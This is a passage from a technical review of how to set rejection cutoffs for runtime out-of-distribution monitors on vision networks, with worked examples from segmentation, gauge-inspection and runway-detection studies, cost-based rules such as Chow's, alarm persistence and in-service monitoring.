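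The feature vector for a pixel was the network's 19 class probabilities. For each class, the team estimated a mean and a covariance matrix from up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They measured each new pixel's distance from the network's predicted class and rejected pixels beyond a cutoff. The 19 probabilities sum to 1, so one of them is redundant and the covariance matrix has no exact inverse. The distances therefore depend partly on how the software handles the missing inverse.

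The team set hypothetical requirements of at most 15 per cent risk and at least 50 per cent coverage of pixels. Risk here is 1 minus the *intersection over union*, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the area they cover together. The table shows each network's coverage, in per cent, at 15 per cent risk. The second column shows the larger DeepLab network's risk before any rejection.

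| Test images | Risk before | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe) | 25.3 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 31.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K (United States) | 42.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 42.7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

On images like the training set, rejecting about 1 per cent of pixels was enough. On the American and Israeli images, no useful coverage remained. The distance also separated pixels less well on those images, where the network itself was less reliable. For the larger DeepLab network, the distance's AUC fell from 0.88 on the new Cityscapes images to 0.73 and 0.69.

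A small change in the permitted risk can determine whether a network passes. The larger DeepLab network failed on A2D2 because it kept only 42.7 per cent of the pixels at 15 per cent risk, but at 15.24 per cent it would have kept 50 per cent and passed. On BDD100K, even the best network needed a permitted risk of 28.59 per cent to keep half the pixels. Some of the difference between datasets comes from different camera directions and labelling rules.

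These risks are based on intersection over union, so they are not comparable with error rates such as the accepted error E in the slope formula. If they were shares of wrong pixels, rejecting 6.5 per cent of the Karlsruhe pixels could not lower the risk from 25.3 per cent to the reported 15. Even if every rejected pixel were wrong, the risk would fall only to 20.1 per cent. There is still good reason to use a measure other than plain accuracy, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes is often unsuitable for pixel-level tasks.

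The coverages are also optimistic. Henriksson and colleagues varied the cutoff in 60 steps between the smallest and largest distance in each image, then averaged the results across images at each step. Each point on a curve therefore combines results from different cutoffs, and no single cutoff would reproduce it. They call the procedure infeasible in operation and present the results as the best the distance could achieve.

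On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the cutoff tightened, although the researchers had expected risk to fall steadily. They suggest that the monitor was removing correct pixels before wrong ones.

### Gauge inspection at three quantiles

In February 2026, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* compared cutoffs at the 90, 95 and 100 per cent quantiles of a calibration set. The task was to tell whether a robot's zoom camera had a good view of a gauge. A video counted as a success if the robot could read the gauge, as a known failure if something blocked the gauge or the angle was poor, and as out-of-distribution if glare, shadow or blur prevented a reading.

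The team trained one network on 14 successful videos and another on 14 failures, each to predict the next frame. They gave every frame pair a score, such as the Mahalanobis distance of the network's internal features, and kept the highest score in each video. They then set a cutoff for each network using separate calibration sets of 45 successes and 37 failures. They classed a video as out-of-distribution if it exceeded both cutoffs, and if it fell within only one, they gave it that network's label.

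The table shows the percentage of test videos that the system labelled correctly, for the Mahalanobis distance and for the error in predicting the next frame's internal features:

| Quantile | Mahalanobis: OOD | Mahalanobis: success | Prediction error: OOD | Prediction error: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8.9 |

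The reported results show no trade-off for the Mahalanobis distance, since the loosest cutoff accepts every success and still catches every out-of-distribution video. However, the success figures of 90 and 95 per cent are weak evidence about the availability a user would get on new videos. They cannot be counts from the 45 test videos, where 40 correct would be 88.9 per cent and 41 would be 91.1. They match the chosen quantiles exactly, as figures from the calibration videos would by construction.

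The team reports that the Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit the calibration set. With so many features, inverting the covariance matrix was unstable, and the test could flag a valid success as out-of-distribution merely because it looked different. Shrinkage and principal components made the distance more stable but removed much of the separation between ordinary and out-of-distribution videos. If the team estimated the mean and covariance from the same calibration videos it used to set the cutoff, that would explain part of the overfitting.

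The calibration sets are so small that a real difference between cutoffs at the 90 and 95 per cent quantiles would be hard to see. With 45 calibration videos and an intended false-rejection rate of 10 per cent, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

With the prediction error, which the team preferred, loosening the cutoffs reduces detection of out-of-distribution videos from 90.6 per cent to zero, the usual drawback of a loose cutoff. Unexpectedly, the system also labels fewer successes correctly. It uses two cutoffs, and a video counts as a success only if it lies beyond the failure cutoff. As that cutoff loosens, more successes fall within it. Loosening both cutoffs in such a system therefore does not necessarily make more outputs usable.

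### Runway detection with three monitors

Dario and colleagues measured Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost for their runway detector in April 2026. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one closely (an intersection over union of 0.7).

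Three monitors worked one after another. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. The OOD monitor used the four image properties from the DLR design, but with a separate quantile range for each property and not the Mahalanobis distance. The third monitor compared the network's internal features with boxes drawn around the features of correct detections. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

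| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Availability | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined Safety Gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. They also say that this level of availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

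The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent, because the monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. The three monitors stopped about 215 errors, while rejecting the same share of images at random would have stopped about 182.

The OOD monitor alone did barely better than random rejection on these images. It rejected about 422 of them and stopped about 91 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have stopped about 85. In terms of the slope formula, errors were no more common than average among the images at its limits, so tightening those limits would reduce availability with almost no gain in accuracy. The monitor on internal features was more selective, and 38 per cent of the images it rejected had errors.

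The OOD monitor also rejected 19 per cent of the test images, far more than its limits might suggest. Even if all four ranges had limits at both ends set at 1 per cent quantiles, the team's example, the monitor could reject at most 8 per cent of the training images. The test images show different runways, and some of them, unlike the training images, lie outside the ODD.

### The same cutoff on degraded images

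The OOD monitor's main purpose is to catch degraded images. Dario and colleagues tested it on their corrupted runway images with every limit unchanged. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor alone:

| Images | Error with no monitor | SG | AC | Availability | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 0.041 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 0.060 | 0.134 | 80.6% | 40.6% |
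| Fog, light | 24.2% | 0.089 | 0.311 | 60.0% | 25.5% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 0.199 | 0.587 | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Brightness, slight | 28.1% | 0.238 | 0.572 | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| Noise, slight | 31.9% | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.2% | too few images |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0% | undefined |

With the limits fixed, availability ranged from 81 per cent to zero and did not follow the network's error rate. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the errors but left availability unchanged, because it hardly moved the four image properties beyond their limits. Slight noise caused fewer errors than the blur but made the detector almost completely unavailable, even though the network was still right on 68 per cent of the noisy images.

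In the blur and fog rows, the accepted error is higher than the error with no monitor, because the OOD monitor rejected images that were, on average, easier for the network than the ones it kept. With medium frosted blur, adding the monitor on internal features lowered availability to 67 per cent but left the accepted error at about 41 per cent.

Availability Cost can be misleading under shift. In the two noise rows, it is much lower for strong noise than for slight noise, although the monitor leaves the detector unusable in both cases. It is lower only because the network produces fewer correct outputs under strong noise, so there are fewer to lose.

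Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate on such images is acceptable because the conditions are rare. That is reasonable for average availability, which would fall only from 80.9 to 79.7 per cent if 2 per cent of landings took place in medium fog and the rest in clear conditions. But fog usually lasts for a whole approach, so on those landings the crew would have the detector for about one image in five.

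## How should the cutoff be chosen for a given system?

Engineers can choose a cutoff by fixing the false-rejection rate, by requiring a minimum accuracy on accepted inputs, or by minimising expected cost. These three rules require different information and can give different cutoffs for the same system.

### Fixing the false-rejection rate

Choosing the cutoff by its false-rejection rate requires only in-distribution data. The engineer picks a rate, such as 1 per cent, and sets the cutoff at the distance that 1 per cent of the calibration set exceeds. This suits a monitor for unforeseen faults, because nobody has labelled errors from those, and a system whose fallback has limited capacity. For example, if a factory camera takes 2,000 pictures a day and an inspector has time to look at 20, a rate of 1 per cent would fill the inspector's time with ordinary pictures, while a rate of 0.5 per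 cent would leave room for ten unusual ones.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows this kind of rule. A network finds points such as runway corners in a camera image and predicts its uncertainty about each one. Because the network can be confidently wrong on OOD images, the system also checks whether the points fit the runway's known shape. It finds the aircraft position that best explains the points, computes where they should appear from that position, and adds up the squared differences between the computed and detected locations, each divided by the predicted variance.

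Four corners have eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the sum therefore follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a cutoff of 9.21 rejects 1 per cent of good images. (The printed algorithm compares the chi-square density with the threshold, where it needs the cumulative probability. With two degrees of freedom the density never exceeds 0.5, so a threshold of 0.99 would reject nothing.)

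### Meeting an accuracy requirement

If a hazard analysis or a customer sets a maximum error rate, the engineer can choose the cutoff that gives the highest availability while staying within that limit. This requires labelled operating inputs, often more than expected.

In the earlier example of 10,000 labelled inputs, a limit of 1.25 per cent on accepted error selects the 95 per cent quantile, where the component made 115 errors on 9,500 accepted inputs, or 1.21 per cent. But the true rate could be as high as 1.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The 90 per cent quantile, with 90 errors on 9,000 accepted inputs, meets the requirement because its upper limit is about 1.2 per cent. An engineer who has to demonstrate the requirement therefore has to use the 90 per cent quantile, which lowers availability by another five points, or label more data. If the true rate at the 95 per cent quantile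 is 1.21 per cent, it would take about 200,000 accepted inputs to show that it is below 1.25 per cent.

### Minimising the expected cost

The third rule weighs the two kinds of loss against each other. Let L be the cost of accepting a wrong output and R the cost of rejecting any output, and suppose that accepting a correct output costs nothing. For an input on which the component is wrong with probability e, accepting costs eL on average and rejecting costs R. Rejecting is cheaper when eL > R, which gives

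reject if e > R/L.

This is Chow's rule. Dang and colleagues describe C. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) as the foundation of later research on rejection cutoffs.

In the example, the four groups divided by the 90, 95 and 99 per cent quantiles have error rates of 1, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. With a cost ratio R/L of 0.02, the monitor should reject the last three groups, so the cutoff is the 90 per cent quantile. A ratio of 0.08 selects the 95 per cent quantile, and a ratio of 0.20 selects the 99 per cent quantile. Adding up the costs for all 10,000 inputs, with an accepted error costing 1, confirms this:

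| Cutoff | Errors accepted | Inputs rejected | Cost at ratio 0.02 | At 0.08 | At 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 0 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 99% quantile | 155 | 100 | 157 | 163 | **175** |
| 95% quantile | 115 | 500 | 125 | **155** | 215 |
| 90% quantile | 90 | 1,000 | **110** | 170 | 290 |

A rough estimate of the ratio is often enough, since any value between 0.05 and 0.10 selects the 95 per cent quantile here. Above 0.30, the monitor causes more loss than it prevents. Below 0.01, rejecting every input gives the lowest loss, so the fallback should handle all inputs.

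The rule compares the cost ratio with the error rate at the cutoff, not with the average error rate of all accepted inputs. If the ratio is 0.02 and the cutoff is the 95 per cent quantile, the monitor should also reject the inputs just inside the cutoff, because their error rate is 5 per cent. The average error rate of accepted inputs is only 1.21 per cent, so using the average by mistake would leave the cutoff too loose.

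Chow's rule gives a single cutoff on distance only if errors become more common as distance grows. In the two-class example, the component was most often wrong on inputs between the classes, so no single cutoff on distance follows the rule. An engineer can still compute the total loss at each cutoff and choose the cutoff where it is lowest, but a better score than distance would help more.

### How the fallback changes the answer

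The consequences of rejecting an input depend on what the system does next. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options. The most common is to switch to a simpler control algorithm that doesn't use the learned component. This is hard to arrange for vision, because a simple controller still needs information about its surroundings. Many systems therefore hand control to a person or brake hard. Handing over control can be hazardous when the person has to react fast, and braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway. Other systems switch to a backup sensor, or remove a known kind of noise from the image and run the network again.

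The same component, making the same errors, can need a different cutoff depending on its fallback. Suppose, using invented rates, that one accepted error in 100 leads to an accident. If a slower conventional algorithm takes over and one takeover in 5,000 leads to an accident, the ratio of the two accident rates is 0.0002/0.01 = 0.02, which puts the cutoff at the 90 per cent quantile. If the fallback is a sudden handover and one in 500 leads to an accident, the ratio is 0.20, which puts the cutoff at the 99 per cent quantile.

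A fallback can also make the same mistakes as the component. If it is wrong with probability f on a rejected input, and using it costs a further c in delay or effort, then R = fL + c and the rule becomes

reject if e > f + c/L.

Even a free fallback would increase the number of errors in the 5 per cent group if it were wrong on 6 per cent of those inputs. Engineers have to measure the fallback's error rate, f, on inputs that the monitor rejects, because the fog that causes errors by a network may also cause errors by a pilot or a conventional algorithm.

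*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of rejecting an input in several applications. A car's traffic-sign reader can occasionally reject an input if it reads the sign soon enough afterwards. A rejection by a pedestrian detector is likely to trigger emergency braking. Aerospace systems cannot stop, so they have to keep operating even when an input is rejected.

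The harm from a false alarm or an undetected error also changes during a single operation. Aborting a landing is routine at 500 metres but may be dangerous just above the ground, where an undetected error is also more dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. An engineer can set a separate cutoff for each phase, but must estimate the ratio of the two harms each time.

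### From single frames to alarms

A false-rejection rate that looks small per frame can still produce too many alarms. At 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent rate gives 18 false rejections a minute. If the crew can accept one false alarm an hour and each rejection raises an alarm, the rate can be at most one in 108,000 frames. The calibration method would then need at least 107,999 calibration frames.

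Under a *persistence rule*, the system acts only after several rejections in a row. Similarly, Khokhar and colleagues note that railway control systems treat a component as faulty when it has exchanged no information for many consecutive cycles.

Suppose the system acts only after three consecutive rejections. If frames were independent, the monitor would reject any three consecutive good frames with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and false alarms would occur about once every nine hours. For a fault that the monitor detects on every frame, the system would raise an alarm two frames, or 0.07 seconds, later than if it acted on a single rejection.

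The delay is much longer for faults that the monitor detects only sometimes. If it rejects a share q of faulty frames, independently, the average wait for k rejections in a row is

(1 − qᵏ) / ((1 − q)qᵏ) frames.

In the earlier engine example, the monitor rejected only 19 per cent of readings when the fuel-flow sensor stuck at its average. At 30 readings a second, it takes an average of 0.2 seconds to get one rejection and 6 seconds to get three in a row.

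The calculation for good frames underestimates false alarms because successive frames resemble each other. Suppose the monitor still rejects 1 per cent of good frames overall, but after rejecting one frame it rejects the next with probability 0.9. The probability that it rejects three consecutive frames is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8 per cent, which is 8,100 times the figure for independent frames. Rejections come in runs of ten frames on average, and the three-frame rule produces about 87 false alarms an hour. To get below one an hour, the system would have to require 46 rejections in a row, which delays a response by 1.5 seconds even if the monitor detects the fault on every frame.

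Engineers should run the complete rule on recordings of whole flights and count the alarms. If they find none in T hours, the true rate is below about 3/T an hour with 95 per cent confidence, assuming that alarms occur independently at a steady rate. Three hours without an alarm therefore support a limit of one alarm an hour, but a limit of one in 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours without one.

Separate cutoffs for disabling and restoring a component stop the system from switching back and forth. With a single cutoff of 3, a distance that wavers between 2.9 and 3.1 causes the monitor to disable and restore the component repeatedly. If the monitor disables the component above 3 and restores it only below 2.5, the same distance causes it to disable the component once. The second cutoff doesn't delay the response, but it keeps the component disabled for longer, which reduces availability.

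The reset condition needs as much care as the trip condition. Suppose a monitor of four Gaussian features trips when the distance exceeds 3.64, its 99 per cent quantile, and resets after 30 consecutive frames below 3.08, its 95 per cent quantile. Once conditions are back to normal, the reset takes 2.4 seconds on average at 30 frames per second if the frames are independent, because one normal frame in 20 exceeds 3.08 and restarts the count. If the reset cutoff were the median, the reset would take about two years on average, because half of the normal frames would restart the count.

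**Decisions over a window** use the average distance of recent frames, which makes small but lasting changes easier to detect. Suppose the distance of good frames is Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fault raises the mean to 3. For single frames, a cutoff of 3.16 falsely rejects 1 per cent of good frames and catches 37 per cent of faulty ones. If frames are independent, the average over 30 frames has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the cutoff can drop to 2.21 for the same false rejection rate. The average typically crosses this cutoff seven frames after the fault begins, or 0.23 seconds at 30 frames per second, and then stays above it.

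Correlation between frames also weakens this method. If frames k apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, 30 frames hold about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The cutoff for the average then has to be 2.77, and the delay grows to about 0.8 seconds.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, choose the window length by *power analysis*, which finds the number of samples needed to detect a difference of a given size. For a test of an average with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the number is

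n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where δ is the shift in standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 takes about 31 independent frames, or one second, and a shift of 0.2 takes about 196, or 6.5 seconds.

The SafeML method compares the distribution of a batch of inputs with that of the training data. The system can collect more data before deciding if the difference is slightly above the threshold, or call an operator at once if it is far above.

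Farhad and colleagues set the initial threshold at the measured difference between misclassified inputs and the training data. This difference is hard to measure when a component makes few errors. Their network classified German traffic signs with 99.73 per cent accuracy, so to get enough misclassified inputs they had to treat one class of sign as unknown, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5 per cent.

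### Do cutoffs hold for faults nobody foresaw?

Setting a cutoff from labelled errors assumes that future errors will resemble them. In their 2024 study, Dang and colleagues tested this assumption with 24 monitors on small-image networks, including the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer before classification. The nine threats were of the same kinds as in the tests by Guérin and colleagues: unknown classes, image damage and deliberate attacks. Each threat in turn was the target, and they compared four sets of images for choosing the cutoff:

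- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the target threat
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

The team chose each cutoff to maximise one of two measures. The *g-mean* is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of rejections that were errors. In early runs, maximising F1 led the monitor to reject every test image in 116 of 864 cases, so the team balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs before using F1.

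Cutoffs chosen with the target threat performed best. Adding the other eight threats did not reliably make up for a missing target, since it helped when the team maximised F1 but hurt when they maximised the g-mean. Cutoffs chosen on ordinary images by maximising the g-mean scored higher on the g-mean than those chosen on the other eight threats by maximising F1, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. Adding the target to the other eight made no significant difference, probably because they outnumbered it.

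One case used the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an attack that makes small changes to each image. Dang and colleagues picked it because the cutoffs differed unusually widely. The score was the same in every row, with an AUC of 84.8 per cent, and all figures are percentages. The last two columns follow from the published ones:

| Images used to choose the cutoff | Measure | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Availability | Accepted error |
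|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | F1 | 97 | 45 | 42 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary and target | F1 | 91 | 32 | 53 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary and other threats | F1 | 94 | 35 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary | g-mean | 91 | 32 | 53 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary and target | g-mean | 88 | 29 | 56 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary and other threats | g-mean | 61 | 16 | 73 | 13.4 |

The best row depends on what errors and rejections cost in the given system, which neither measure takes into account. When the cutoff maximises the g-mean, the error rate among outputs at the cutoff equals the number of errors caught divided by the sum of errors caught and correct outputs accepted. By Chow's rule, this error rate is the cost ratio that the measure implies, which is 0.29 in the fifth row. If only 2 per cent of outputs were wrong, the same shares of errors caught and correct outputs accepted would imply a ratio of 0.025, even though the costs of an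 error and a rejection had not changed.

The study ranks the four approaches across many cases, so it shows that knowing the threat helps but not how much it typically helps. Another limit is that even the approach restricted to ordinary images used labelled mistakes on those images, which a plain false-rejection rule does not need.

A cutoff can also fail when engineers copy it to another component. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), rejected every output with confidence below 0.8. On network data that included attacks missing from the training set, this cutoff rejected 62 per cent of a logistic regression's outputs but none of a decision tree's, because the tree gives every output full confidence.

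A stronger monitor in the same paper added a second classifier to check the inputs. It cut a random forest's errors from 12.3 to 2.5 per cent of all outputs by rejecting 22.3 per cent of the outputs, but over half of those rejected were correct. On data about air and oil leaks in a control system, the same monitor stopped 99.8 per cent of the errors and rejected almost no correct outputs. The team chose the cutoff of 0.8 after looking at the experimental results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

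In the 2026 benchmark, Khokhar and colleagues tested whether a rejection rule can transfer to new tasks. They trained a monitor on 26 tabular datasets and tested it on five others, and repeated this with different splits. For images, they trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. The monitor combines several measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement between classifiers, but does not use the Mahalanobis distance.

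With one network, the monitor reduced errors on food photographs from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent, but it reduced errors on flowers and facial expressions only slightly. On one set of network data, a logistic regression was wrong 22.63 per cent of the time. The monitor caught every error and rejected 22.64 per cent of outputs, so almost none of its rejections were unnecessary. The monitor also made classification four to five times slower.

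These results do not overturn the 2024 findings. Each new task had its own classifier, and the team fitted the uncertainty measures to data from that task. The benchmark therefore tests whether one rejection rule works on many tasks, but not whether it would catch a fault missing from a task's own data. When designers have no specific threat in mind, setting the cutoff from in-distribution data is still the better-supported choice. They can then use known faults to test the monitor separately.

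### A procedure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how such checks can support a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by documents, that a system is acceptably safe in its stated conditions. The steps below combine the paper's requirements with the points above.

1. Describe what the system does after a rejection in each phase of operation. Estimate the cost ratio, or the number of false alarms that the crew can handle.
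2. Divide the data into separate parts for fitting the mean and covariance, setting the cutoff and testing it. Keep each flight or site in one part.
3. Write down the selection rule before looking at the results. Apply it to the calibration set, then fix the cutoff and any persistence rule.
4. Have people who did not build the component test it, as Hodge and colleagues require for verifying the model. Report false rejections and accepted errors for each operating condition.
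5. Test the whole system in simulation, with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.
6. Record the rule, the costs, the data and the cutoffs that the team considered and turned down, with reasons.

Hodge and colleagues' account of where a model fails helps in choosing conditions for the fourth step. A sign reader for European roads may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, a rare European sign with too few training images, or a sign that it failed to learn despite having examples. A test set should cover all three, with enough inputs in each condition. Even 300 accepted inputs without an error only show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, so testing ten conditions to that standard would take 3,000 accepted inputs.

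EASA's guidance requires the system to deactivate a component that has left its operational design domain. A persistence rule delays that deactivation, so an engineer who adds one to the domain check needs to show that the delay is safe. An altitude limit may not need a persistence rule, because measured altitude fluctuates less from frame to frame than an image's Mahalanobis distance does.

### Watching the rejection rate in service

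Hodge and colleagues also call for a plan to monitor the system in operation, because its environment will change. The plan should state what happens immediately after an alert and how the team will assess the alert's impact and correct its cause. The rejection rate is convenient to monitor because it needs no labels. Engineers should compare whole flights with the calibration flights, because rejections cluster.

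A rise in rejections may mean that the monitor is correctly detecting unusual inputs, and loosening the cutoff to bring the rate back to normal could make it accept them. Suppose 5 per cent of recent frames come from a dirty lens and have the largest distances. If the team reset the cutoff to the 99 per cent quantile of recent frames, the monitor would accept four-fifths of the dirty ones. Software that recalibrates to hold the rejection rate at 1 per cent would make this change automatically.

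To decide whether to loosen the cutoff, the team can label 200 inputs that fall between the current cutoff and the proposed one, then check the component's outputs against the labels. At a cost ratio of 0.08, loosening is justified only if the error rate among these inputs is below 8 per cent. If 60 outputs are wrong, the rate is about 30 per cent and the cutoff should stay where it is. If two are wrong, the rate is almost certainly below 8 per cent and the cutoff can be loosened. The team should test the new cutoff on fresh data before using it.

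Storing rejected inputs makes this check possible and, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, provides data for retraining. Retraining a network changes its internal features, so a monitor that uses them needs a new mean, covariance matrix and cutoff.

An unusually low rejection rate also deserves attention. If a camera freezes on an ordinary picture, every frame has the same small distance and the monitor accepts them all. A run of good frames can also last a minute or more without a rejection, so the team should compare any rejection-free period with the longest ones in the calibration flights.
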